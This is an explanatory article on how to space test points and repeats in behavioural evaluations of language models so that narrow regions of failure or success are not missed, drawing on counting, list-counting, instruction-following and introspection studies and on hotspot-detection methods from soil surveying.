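# Spacing test points in behavioural evaluations of language models, and finding narrow regions of failure

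## What a behaviour map shows and what can lie between its test points

A behavioural evaluation tests what a language model does with given inputs, without inspecting its internal workings. Many such evaluations vary one property of the input, such as the length of a document or the number of steps in a calculation, to find where the model starts to fail. The result is a behaviour map, which gives the model's success probability, estimated from tests, as a function of one or more controlled parameters. Success probability is the chance that the model succeeds on one test at a given setting of those parameters.

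To make a map, the evaluator picks a parameter and some values of it at which to test the model. Each value is a test point, and a set of test points chosen in advance is a grid. Choosing each new test point based on the results so far is adaptive sampling. The distance between neighbouring test points is the spacing, which can be a difference, such as every 10 words, or a ratio, such as each length double the last. At each test point the evaluator runs one or more tests, scores each as a success or a failure, and plots the share of successes. A further test at the same test point is a repeat, which can be a new sample from the model on the same item or a new item of the same kind. A model set to always pick its most probable next word will give nearly the same answer each time it is tested on the same item, so only new items add information.

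Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, made maps of this kind for 205 models. They gave each model strings of identical items and asked how many there were, testing each length once in ascending order and scoring each reply as exactly right or not. They then used a statistical fit to all the results to estimate the fitted boundary, the length at which replies change from mostly right to mostly wrong. For Claude Fable 5 it was 317 items. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of models that count objects in pictures, plots exact accuracy against the number of objects and reduces each curve to a single "counting range". Some of those ranges carry a "≥" sign because the model may be able to count beyond the largest number tested.

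A single number of this sort is convenient, but it rests on an assumption about every value that nobody tested.

### One curve and two grids

Suppose we knew a model's true probability of correctly reversing a list of words at every list length from 1 to 1,000. The table gives invented probabilities for ranges of list length, and the test points that fall in each range when an evaluator tests every 100th length or every 10th.

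| List length | True success probability | Test points, spacing 100 | Test points, spacing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 627, except the two rows below | 0.98 | 100, 200, … 600 | 60 points |
| 233 to 256 | 0.05 | none | 240, 250 |
| odd lengths from 401 to 599 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 628 to 692 | falls in a straight line from 0.98 to 0.02 | none | 630, 640, … 690 |
| 693 to 1,000 | 0.02 | 700, 800, 900, 1,000 | 31 points |

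On the coarse grid, the model succeeds almost perfectly at lengths up to 600 and fails almost completely from 700, so an evaluator would naturally infer that it breaks suddenly somewhere in the 600s. The fine grid takes ten times as much testing and shows that the success rate falls gradually, from 0.95 at 630 to 0.65 at 650, 0.35 at 670 and 0.05 at 690. It also shows an unexpected drop in success at 240 and 250. Neither grid includes odd lengths, so the evaluator doesn't learn from either that the model gets most odd-length lists between 401 and 599 wrong.

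Because of these omissions, both grids overstate the model's success rate. If a user's lists are spread evenly over lengths 1 to 600, the true rate is about 83%, but the average over the test points in that range is 98% for the coarse grid and 95% for the fine grid.

### What each omission costs

The slope in the 600s is a transition band, the range over which success probability falls from high to low, defined here as 0.8 to 0.2. In the invented curve, it runs from length 640 to 680. An evaluator whose test points all miss the band still locates the boundary to within the spacing between points. But the gradual decline looks like a sudden drop, and the evaluator doesn't see the lengths at which the model succeeds about half the time.

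Some bands are so wide that this hardly matters. If a task requires *L* correct steps, and each is correct with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the probability of success is 0.99 to the power *L*, which falls to 0.8 at about 22 steps and 0.2 at about 160. Whatever the error rate per step, the length at the upper end of such a band is about seven times the length at the lower end, so a grid that doubles the length each time will put at least two test points in it. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) measured a gradual decline when they tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on increasingly large sums. It solved 93% of sums with three three-digit terms, 75% with five five-digit terms, 41% with seven seven-digit terms and 7% with ten ten-digit terms. Half as many test points would have shown nearly the same pattern. The bands in Dai and Fan's counting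 tests are much narrower.

Researchers have disputed whether abrupt changes in ability as models grow are real or are gradual changes that the tests failed to resolve. The test points in this case are the models that happen to exist. Some researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps came mostly from all-or-nothing scoring, and partly from too few test items and too few large models. They had four sizes of GPT-3 to test, from 350 million to 175 billion trained weights, and the two largest differed by a factor of 26. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the idea that the jumps disappear, and points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where discontinuities remain. On a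 behaviour map, a drop between two neighbouring test points could likewise be a true step or any slope that fits in the gap.

The hole at lengths 233 to 256 is an isolated region, meaning a range of inputs where the model fails among successes, or succeeds among failures. Missing it is worse than missing a transition band because the coarse map gives no sign of it. The results at 200 and 300 are the same as they would be for a model without the hole. Real cases can be one value wide. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used word problems with interchangeable numbers and found that a single value, the fraction 2/7 in a problem about coloured balls, accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures.

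Similar failures occur where the neighbours are rewordings rather than numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups its prompts into families of four similar ones. For the twelve best models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt, while the model solved the other three on all six runs. Alone, this is weak evidence of isolated regions, since rare random errors would produce much the same pattern. But different models tended to fail on the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt, so the failures depend partly on the prompts themselves.

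An isolated success can mislead just as badly. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 common English words, with 20 lists at each length. The model Gemma 2 27B scored 0.90 at length 5, 0.25 at 7, 0.15 at both 8 and 9, 0.75 at 10 and 0.10 at 11. An evaluator who tested only lengths 5, 10 and 15 would have recorded 0.90, 0.75 and 0.00, and wrongly concluded that the model copes with lists of up to about ten items. The model's most common wrong answer across the whole test was "10", so its high score at length 10 probably reflects a habit of giving that answer.

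The failure at odd lengths is a repeating failure, meaning that it recurs at regular intervals of a parameter. Ait Hou and colleagues found a clear example in Qwen 2.5 32B, which often answers with a nearby even number when the true count is odd. At lengths 10 to 15, its scores on common words were 1.00, 0.05, 0.75, 0.25, 0.85 and 0.00. The model looks fairly good on a grid of even lengths and very poor on a grid of odd lengths, and either map would look smooth and plausible. A fine enough grid must hit an isolated region of failure, but it can still miss a repeating failure if the spacing remains a multiple of the interval at which the failure recurs. In the invented example, an evaluator could reduce the spacing from 100 to 10 to 2 and still never test an odd length.

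### Detecting, locating and estimating

An evaluator may want to know whether an isolated region exists, where its edges are, or how often the model succeeds inside it. Each of these aims requires a different test design.

To detect a region, an evaluator needs a test point inside it and enough repeats there to notice the change. The invented hole is 24 lengths wide, so any grid with a spacing of 24 or less will hit it. If the model fails at 240 and 250 but succeeds at 230 and 260, the hole is between 11 and 29 lengths wide, and only tests between 230 and 240 or between 250 and 260 can locate its edges more precisely. To estimate the success probability inside the hole, the evaluator needs repeats at points already known to lie in it. Ten failures in ten tests would be unsurprising if the true probability were 0.05, but they would also happen about one time in ten if it were 0.2.

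Dai and Fan's fit addresses the same three aims for a boundary. They fit two success rates to the record, one above a half for lengths up to some cut and one below a half beyond it. They declare a boundary only if two rates score better than one on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra fitted number. This comparison determines whether a boundary exists, the cut gives its location, and the two rates estimate success on either side. Each rate draws on results at many lengths, so one test per length is enough.

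The fit can represent only one change. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated error, and a single scan with one test per length cannot distinguish a chance error from a length that the model always gets wrong. This limitation is acceptable when the goal is to find where counting breaks down, but a search for isolated regions of failure would need to repeat the tests that produced those errors.

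### Resolution along the parameter and in probability

The spacing between test points determines how small a change along the parameter a map can show, while the number of repeats determines how precisely it estimates the probability of a behaviour at each point. Closer spacing and more repeats cannot substitute for each other. For example, a thousand tests at length 200 do not show how the model behaves at length 240.

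With *n* tests at a point, the observed success rate can change only in steps of 1/*n*. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that with *n* samples on a problem, a pass rate below 1/*n* will likely look like zero. They were measuring how often small models solve mathematics problems, where true pass rates can be tiny. They drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from each model and continued until they had 10 successes or 32,768 samples. Resolution was a key consideration, but they chose the exact minimum to have more samples than the 10,000 attempts per problem that their analysis covered. The 1/*n* limit is a rule of thumb. When *n* is large and the true pass rate is exactly 1/*n*, all *n* samples fail about 37% of the time. Seeing no successes becomes more likely than seeing at least one only when the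 pass rate is below roughly 0.7/*n*.

An earlier experiment gives a sense of how much can go undetected below that limit. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), four small models attempted two tasks that were very hard for them, with 1, 100 or 10,000 random samples per item. Given enough samples, the models passed most items at least once. One success in 10,000 may be luck rather than ability, but it still means that the probability of success is above zero.

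The same limit applies to failures. Hiss and colleagues drew eight samples per question and call a question saturated when all eight answers are correct. A model that fails a question 5% of the time would still pass that test about two times in three.

An evaluator with few repeats at each test point can pool results from several points, which gives more precise estimates of probability but less detail along the parameter. Ait Hou and colleagues considered 20 lists too few to judge any single length, so they combined five kinds of list and compared 300 prompts at lengths 10, 12 and 14 with 300 at lengths 11, 13 and 15. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the difference in accuracy was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.47. Pooling revealed this difference because it kept even and odd lengths separate. If they had averaged neighbouring lengths instead (10 with 11, 12 with 13, 14 with 15), the common-word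 scores would have been about 0.53, 0.50 and 0.43, and the model would have appeared to be right about half the time at every length.

A plan's detectable width is the narrowest region that the plan would have found with a stated probability, such as 95%, and it depends on both kinds of resolution. Suppose test points are 10 lengths apart, each point gets one test, and any failure counts as a find. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time inside a region 10 lengths wide, this plan has a 95% chance of finding the region, wherever it lies. If the model succeeds half the time inside the region, a 95% chance requires either a region 50 lengths wide or five tests at each point. Counting any failure as a find also causes false alarms. Where the true success probability is 0.98, sixty test points with one test each will produce about one failure by chance.

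## How narrow the regions are in tested models

Whether a plan's detectable width is small enough depends on how wide the regions are, and few evaluators have tested closely enough to measure their width. The best evidence on transition bands comes from the counting tests by Dai and Fan, who tested every length and repeated some of the scans. In those tests, success usually fell from 0.8 to 0.2 over a range of lengths about a tenth of the fitted boundary. Success falls far more gradually in several other tasks. Some models fail at every second length, so each region of failure is only one value wide.

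### Transition bands in counting

Dai and Fan used strings of the letter "a" separated by commas, with a ceiling of 3,000 items. Some models can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, and scanning these both ways brought the number of measurements to 296. A scan normally stopped once the fit had found a boundary and the success rate beyond it was clearly below a half. The median fitted boundary was 50 items and the highest was 627.

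A single trial at each length can locate a large drop in success rate but can't show how steep it is. The researchers therefore rescanned ten models five times each, starting at about 80% of the boundary length found in the first scan. They pooled the five scans and averaged each length with the five lengths on either side. The band runs from the last length at which this smoothed success rate was at least 0.8 to the first at which it was 0.2 or less.

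| Model | Boundary in first scan | Last length at 0.8 or more | First length at 0.2 or less | Width | Width ÷ boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 205 | 216 | 11 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 98 | 107 | 9 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 103 | 98 | 107 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 396 | 426 | 30 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 313 | 345 | 32 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 347 | 391 | 44 | 0.12 |
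| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 133 | 159 | 26 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 86 | 104 | 18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 93 | 134 | 41 | 0.43 |

The median width is 26 lengths, or a tenth of the boundary. They give no width for the tenth model, Claude Opus 5.

The smoothing sets a minimum for these widths. If a model went from always right to always wrong between two neighbouring lengths, averaging over 11 lengths would spread the drop over 7. The bands of GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.4 are only slightly wider than that, so their true width may be a few lengths at most. Pooling also widens a band when the boundary shifts from scan to scan. For Claude Sonnet 5, the boundary was at 89 or 90 in three scans and at 100 in two, so its 18-length band may combine steeper drops from different scans.

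Some of the partial success is real, though. GPT-5.2 gave both right and wrong answers at 61% of the lengths that all five scans covered. A single test at any of those lengths would have given a success or a failure largely by chance.

All ten models have boundaries of 92 or more, well above the median of 50. If the same proportion held for a model with a boundary of 50, its band would be about five items wide. Dai and Fan did not rescan any model with a boundary that low.

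### The fitted boundary and the first error

The two-rate fit described in the previous section tries every possible cut in a scan. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the shares of correct answers up to the cut and beyond it, the log-likelihood of the whole record is:

ℓ = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*n*₁ − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n*₂ − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tests on the two sides, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the numbers of correct answers. The fitted boundary is the cut with the highest ℓ that keeps *p*₁ above a half and *p*₂ below it. The Bayesian information criterion then amounts to requiring that ℓ exceed its value for the single-rate fit by more than the natural logarithm of the number of tests.

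Several hundred tests are enough to reveal a drop from perfect answers to 95% correct, and without the condition about a half, the fit could mistakenly place the limit of the model's ability at that drop. Because the condition excludes such drops altogether, an evaluator who cares about the difference between 100% and 95% needs another method.

A simpler measure would be the length of the first wrong answer. Dai and Fan reject it because adding tests to a scan can only move the first error earlier. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time at every length up to 300. On average, its first error comes well before length 300, and how early depends on how densely the lengths are tested. The average is about length 25 with one test per length, about 5 with five tests per length, and about 125 with one test at every fifth length.

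They checked the fit by discarding part of each record. Keeping every second length moved the fitted boundary down by a median of 1 length, and keeping every fifth moved it down by 2. Rounding accounts for most of this. The fitted boundary is the last tested length before the cut, and when only every fifth length is kept, that is on average two lengths below where a full scan would put it. Under the same thinning, the first error moved up by a median of 4 lengths. The mean was higher, at 12, because the first error moved much further in some records.

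The check supports wide spacing only for locating one large drop. Discarding four out of five lengths would usually remove a failure that occurs at only one length without moving the fitted boundary, so the check would not show that the failure had been missed.

### A precise boundary can hide a wide band

Dai and Fan also compute a 95% interval for each fitted boundary. They simulate 200 scans from the fitted success rates to decide how much worse than the best cut another cut can fit and still count as plausible. The median interval is only four lengths wide. This measures uncertainty about where the boundary lies, not the width of the transition.

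For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval for the boundary runs from 95 to 96, while the band runs from 93 to 134. The interval gives the cut that best divides one record into mostly right and mostly wrong answers, so it can be very narrow even when the model still gets a fair share of answers right 30 items past that cut.

The interval from one scan also does not predict where the next scan will find the boundary. The first scan of Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 320, with an interval from 315 to 320, but the five rescans gave 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370. Its boundaries were the most widely spread of the ten rescanned models, even though it was the only one that accepts a temperature setting of zero, at which a model should always pick its most probable next word. The other nine had standard deviations between 0.7% and 6% of the boundary.

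Those rescans probably understate the spread, because they started at about 80% of the known boundary and could not detect one below that point. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started at short lengths put its boundary at 290, 370, 346, 386 and 394. Dai and Fan conclude that a single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20 to 30%. The uncertainty about where a band lies can therefore be larger than the band. The five boundaries for Gemini 3.7 Flash span 104 lengths, while its band is 44 wide. An evaluator who uses one scan to decide where to test closely has to cover much more than the band's expected width.

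The boundary's location also depends on details of the input. Claude Sonnet 4.6's boundary fell from 370 items to 42 when the section sign (§) replaced the comma. Test points spaced 20 items apart would locate the first boundary to within about 5%, but the second only to within about 50%.

### What a constant error rate would predict

The obvious explanation for failure on long inputs is that small errors build up gradually. This explanation predicts a band of a particular width, so it can be tested against the measurements.

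If each item has the same small chance *e* of being miscounted, as in the earlier example of independent steps, the probability of a correct answer for *L* items is close to exp(−*eL*). The success probability therefore falls to *s* at about *L* = ln(1/*s*)/*e*. The last column of the table applies this formula to a model that succeeds half the time at 317 items, the fitted boundary of Claude Fable 5.

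| Success probability | Length in terms of *e* | Length if half of answers are right at 317 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223/*e* | 102 |
| 0.5 | 0.693/*e* | 317 |
| 0.2 | 1.609/*e* | 736 |

The ends of the band differ by a factor of 7.2, as in the earlier example. The band is (ln 4)/*e* wide, which is exactly twice the half-success length of (ln 2)/*e*.

A constant error would give Claude Fable 5 a band of 634 lengths, but its measured band is 32. The typical measured band is a tenth of the boundary, about twenty times narrower than constant error would give. GPT-5.4's band is about forty times narrower, and GPT-5.6 Sol's, the widest relative to its boundary, is still nearly five times narrower.

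The results below the boundary do not match the prediction either. At the error rate that gives 50% success at length 317, a scan with one test per length would contain more than 80 wrong answers before length 313, but Dai and Fan found only a few isolated ones.

The explanation still fails if the error rate varies from test to test. Tests with a high error rate would fail at shorter lengths and tests with a low one at longer lengths, so the average success rate would decline over an even wider range. For a band a tenth as wide as the half-success length, the error rate would have to rise very steeply with length, with the chance of a miscount per item growing about sixfold for every 10% increase. The failures seem to come from something closer to a limit than to an accumulation of slips.

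Dai and Fan offer a partial explanation of this, based on six models whose internal workings they could inspect. Past the boundary, a signal in the early layers still grew with the true count, though more weakly than before it. In the last layer, the signal fell as the true count rose.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole reason for the sharp drop, because the constant-error calculation uses the same scoring and gives a wide band. But the choice of score affects whether a drop appears. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was asked for the whole number, at odd lengths only, its fitted boundary was 367. When it was asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests, up to 479 items. Beyond the boundary, many of its whole-number answers were exactly 100 too low, so the last digit was still correct.

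For test design, the ratio between the ends of a band is often more useful than its width. In Claude Fable 5, the upper end is 1.10 times the lower. A grid that starts at an arbitrary length and doubles it at each step would have about a one in seven chance of including a point inside that band.

### Tasks with gradual declines

Counting identical letters is an unusual task, and it would be a mistake to expect bands this narrow everywhere. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a series of tests that load a model with more and more instructions. One of them, a benchmark called IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, and measures the share of the words it includes. Success declined in three shapes among the 20 models:

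- In o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro it stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions, then fell quickly and became unstable.
- In GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 it fell roughly in a straight line.
- In GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout it fell exponentially, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Only the first shape resembles the counting results. Even the best models followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500, but their accuracy did not complete the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 within the tested range. Kutomanov also describes work by Wang and Sun, who gave models a stream of changing values and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of interfering updates grew by a given factor. A curve like that has no boundary to search for, and a few widely spaced test points would describe it well.

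The share of instructions followed is a more lenient score than the exact answers that Dai and Fan required. In his own experiment, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another, and it made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules. If each of 37 rules applied once and the errors were independent, the whole answer would be right only about 15% of the time. The same behaviour can therefore be far above a transition band on one score and below it on another. Eliav used the stricter score in an experiment that Kutomanov also reviews, and by 80 rules, almost no answers from five models followed every rule.

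In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on logic problems of increasing complexity. Their complexity score is a count of logical operators, such as "and" and "if", weighted by kind, plus a term for the number of reasoning steps. They report that accuracy stays stable and then collapses abruptly at critical levels of complexity, which they compare to ice melting. This claim needs checking against the numbers, so the table gives the accuracy of three of their models in nine bins, from the simplest problems to the most complex.

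| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Qwen3-14B has the largest drop in accuracy between neighbouring bins of any of the 16 models, from 0.70 to 0.46. Most of the others decline by modest steps across the whole range. Guessing gives an accuracy of one third on these problems, so on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to accuracies of 0.87 and 0.47. Thirteen models cross both levels, and they take three to six bins, most often five, to fall from the higher to the lower. By that measure the transition is hard to call abrupt, because it fills about half the range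 of complexity.

Accuracy could still drop sharply on individual kinds of problem. Problems with the same complexity score differ in structure, and the correlation between score and accuracy is only about −0.4. If accuracy dropped sharply at a different score for each kind of problem, the average over all kinds would decline gradually. A wide band on a map that uses a composite measure of difficulty is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour changes gradually on any one kind of input.

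Something similar may happen in *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which gives a model a text description of a grid of cells and a list of changes. The model must then report the final state of every cell. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one change and 13% of the time after 64. With a constant 5% chance of error per change, it would have been right only about 4% of the time after 64. Its accuracy therefore fell more slowly than a constant error rate predicts, whereas in counting it falls faster.

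Xu and colleagues' curve averages over eight kinds of change, and mixing easy and hard kinds spreads a decline over a wider range of sequence lengths. Over sequences of 8 to 64 changes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 79 of 96 grids when each main change relabelled a connected group of cells, but on only 17 of 96 when each one grew or eroded a group by one layer. They tested only 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 changes, so a sharp drop for one kind could easily lie between two of their test points.

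Every model also sometimes gave the right final state for a sequence after failing on a shorter part of it. This could be a sign of isolated regions, but with only one answer per sequence, it could just as well be chance.

### Failures at every other length

The narrowest failures found as length varies are those that repeat. In the list-counting test by Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 1.00 with ten common words but 0.05 with eleven. Test lengths spaced more than one word apart could not include both ten and eleven.

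They gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts. The table compares lengths 10, 12 and 14 with lengths 11, 13 and 15, extending the earlier comparison to all seven models.

| Model | Even minus odd | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.40 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.39 | 0.32 to 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
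| OLMo 2 32B | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.24 | −0.31 to −0.17 |

The failure at odd lengths is strong in some models, weak in the largest Qwen model and absent or reversed in others. Model size does not predict it, since OLMo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B are equally large but differ in how strongly they show it. Model family does not predict it either, since the smaller Gemma model, Gemma 2 9B, has a gap of −0.30. Finding no such failure in one model therefore gives an evaluator little reason to skip the check in the next.

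A negative gap does not necessarily mean that a model fails at every even length. Gemma 2 9B gives the same mid-sized number for most of the longer lists, and is right by accident when a list has that many items. Llama 3.1 70B probably gets some odd lengths right in a similar way, because its most common wrong answer is 11. Only the success rate at each length can distinguish a repeating failure from one favoured answer, because both can produce a negative difference between the two averages.

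The drop at odd lengths does not seem to depend on the exact question. In a small trial, Ait Hou and colleagues had the models supply the count as an argument to a software tool, and the drop persisted in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B. The kind of item matters more, as Qwen 2.5 32B was right on 70% of lists of common words but 92% of lists of random strings. The higher score leaves much less room for failure at odd lengths, so a test with random strings alone might have missed most of the problem.

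These models all belong to generations released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may no longer fail at every second length. Dai and Fan offer some indirect evidence for this. In their scans, the success rate stayed close to 1 at lengths below the boundary, which would be impossible for a model that failed at every second length. But they tested strings of identical letters rather than lists of words, so their results do not settle whether current models alternate between success and failure on lists.

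The scans show isolated successes in newer models. Past the boundary, many wrong answers are round numbers. A model that answers 200 for any length near 200 is right when the true length is 200, so an evaluator who tests only round lengths will see these successes and miss the failures around them. Each success is one value wide, like the failure on the fraction 2/7 described earlier.

### Success only in a middle range

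Some tasks become harder when a setting is moved too far either way, so the model succeeds only between two limits. The clearest example varies the strength of a disturbance inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models could notice a concept that he had placed in their internal processing. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, on a prompt about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He multiplied the resulting pattern, which represents the word, by a chosen strength. He then added it to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

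The experiment used injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination of model, strength and layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with strengths 2 and 4 roughly tied. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

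The 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the test fails at both low and high injection strengths. When the injection is weak, the model typically reports nothing unusual. When it is strong, the concept dominates the answer. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model once replied only that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text is often garbled. An evaluator who had tried only strengths 1 and 8 would have seen mostly failures, of two different kinds, and might have concluded that the model cannot do the task.

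Testing four strengths, each double the last, gives only a rough idea of how wide the middle range is. If success is common at 2 and 4 and rare at 1 and 8, the upper limit could be anything from twice to eight times the lower one. A range from 2.5 to 3.5 would contain no test point. Each rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 trials. Ten successes in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 33%, so the true rates at strengths 2 and 4 could differ a lot even though the observed rates are equal.

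*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma 3 27B with the same four strengths and 500 concepts. The model reported something unusual in 10.8% of trials at strength 2 and about 39% at strength 4, and again never did so in trials without an injection. At strength 2, it both reported something unusual and named the concept in 4.6% of trials. Strength 4 gave the best results overall, so Gemma's range appears to lie higher than that of Claude Opus 4.1, although the same number need not mean an equally strong disturbance in both models.

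The range can also move within one model. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. At higher strengths, the altered model started to become incoherent. The wording of the prompt can matter even more. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a replication on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, locates a detection signal in the middle layers that weakens before reaching the output. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised that model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, so a map made with the original prompt could easily have shown no region of success.

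Researchers disagree about what these detection rates measure. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that an injection may just make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection cannot rule this out, because they would not produce the same bias. Lindsey tested for it by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Such a control has to cover every strength on the map, since a bias absent at one strength could appear at another.

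Averaging over concepts probably makes the range look wider than it is for any single concept. Lindsey notes that the strength at which a model succeeds varies by concept. In Gemma 3 27B at strength 4, the detection rate was 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". To measure the range for "trees", an evaluator would have to test more strengths between 1 and 8, with repeats at each.

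## Choosing the spacing and the number of repeats along one parameter

Once an evaluator has decided the width of the narrowest failure region the test must find, a short calculation gives the spacing. Surveyors developed this method decades ago to find buried ore and contaminated soil, where each borehole or soil sample is a test point. The geometry is simpler for a single parameter because the region is an interval on a line rather than an area of ground.

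### From the width of a region to a spacing

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Set the range, meaning all the parameter values that the conclusion has to cover. Call its length *R*.
2. Choose *w*, the width of the narrowest region worth finding.
3. Choose *p*, the failure rate inside that region. In a search for isolated successes, *p* is the success rate instead.
4. Choose *β*, the acceptable chance of missing such a region.
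5. Work out how many tests have to land inside the region: *m* = ln *β* / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.
6. Use one test per point and a spacing of *d* = *w*/*m*. A wider spacing, up to *w*, also works if each point gets enough repeats for the region to receive *m* tests in all.
7. Pick the first test point at random from the first *d* values, then move up in steps of *d*.

Suppose the range is 1,000 lengths, and the evaluator wants a 95% chance of finding any region 20 lengths wide in which the model fails half the time. Then *m*, the number of tests needed inside the region, is ln 0.05 / ln 0.5, or 4.3, which rounds up to 5. Placing 5 tests in every 20 lengths gives a spacing of 4 lengths and a total of 250 tests.

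The failure rate *p* is usually the hardest of these numbers to choose, since nobody knows it before finding the region. Sego and Wilson (2007) faced the same difficulty with soil sampling, where a sample from contaminated ground can test clean. In *Accounting for False Negatives in Hotspot Detection*, they recommend doing the calculation for contamination that only just reaches the level that matters. For a language model, this means setting *p* to the lowest failure rate that would change a decision. Regions with higher failure rates are then easier to find than the plan assumes.

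The choice of spacing and repeats has a large effect on the number of test runs needed. The table keeps the range at 1,000, the width at 20 and the allowed chance of a miss at 5%.

| Failure rate inside the region | Tests that must land in it | Tests over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 2,950 |

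Halving the width doubles every number in the last column. A region one value wide, like the failure on the fraction 2/7, would need at least one test at every value in the range.

The same calculation can be used to solve for any of its quantities. An engineering standard for soil surveys, *Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns*, lists three uses: finding the risk of missing a spot of a given size, finding the smallest spot that a given grid would detect, and choosing a grid for a given risk. An evaluator with a fixed budget will often need the second, because the budget sets the spacing. *Detection of Geologic Anomalies by Grid Line Search* (Barouch and Kaufman, 1979) quotes the geologist McCammon, who thought that cost usually determines how a search is done, so explorers need to know the uncertainty of the search they can afford more than they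 need an optimum spacing.

### Where the formulas come from

Take whole-number lengths and a spacing of *d*. There are *d* possible grids, one for each starting length from 1 to *d*, and every length in the range belongs to exactly one of them. If a region is *w* lengths wide and *w* is no more than *d*, its lengths belong to *w* different grids. A grid chosen at random therefore has a test point in the region with probability *w*/*d*. If the region is at least as wide as the spacing, every grid has a point in it. The chance of a hit is therefore

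min(1, *w*/*d*).

McCammon's nearly identical rule for mineral surveys, as Barouch and Kaufman summarise it, is that the chance of a survey line crossing a target is roughly proportional to the target's largest dimension divided by the line spacing.

A hit is not yet a find, because the model may succeed at the test point by chance. With *k* points inside the region and *n* tests at each, all the tests succeed, and the evaluator misses the region, with probability

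(1 − *p*)^(*kn*).

Sego and Wilson combine the two parts in the same way. They work out how likely the grid is to hit the hotspot once, twice or more, and multiply each probability by the chance that at least one of those samples gives a positive result. An older method, by Singer and Wickman (1969), assumed that any sample inside a hotspot would reveal it.

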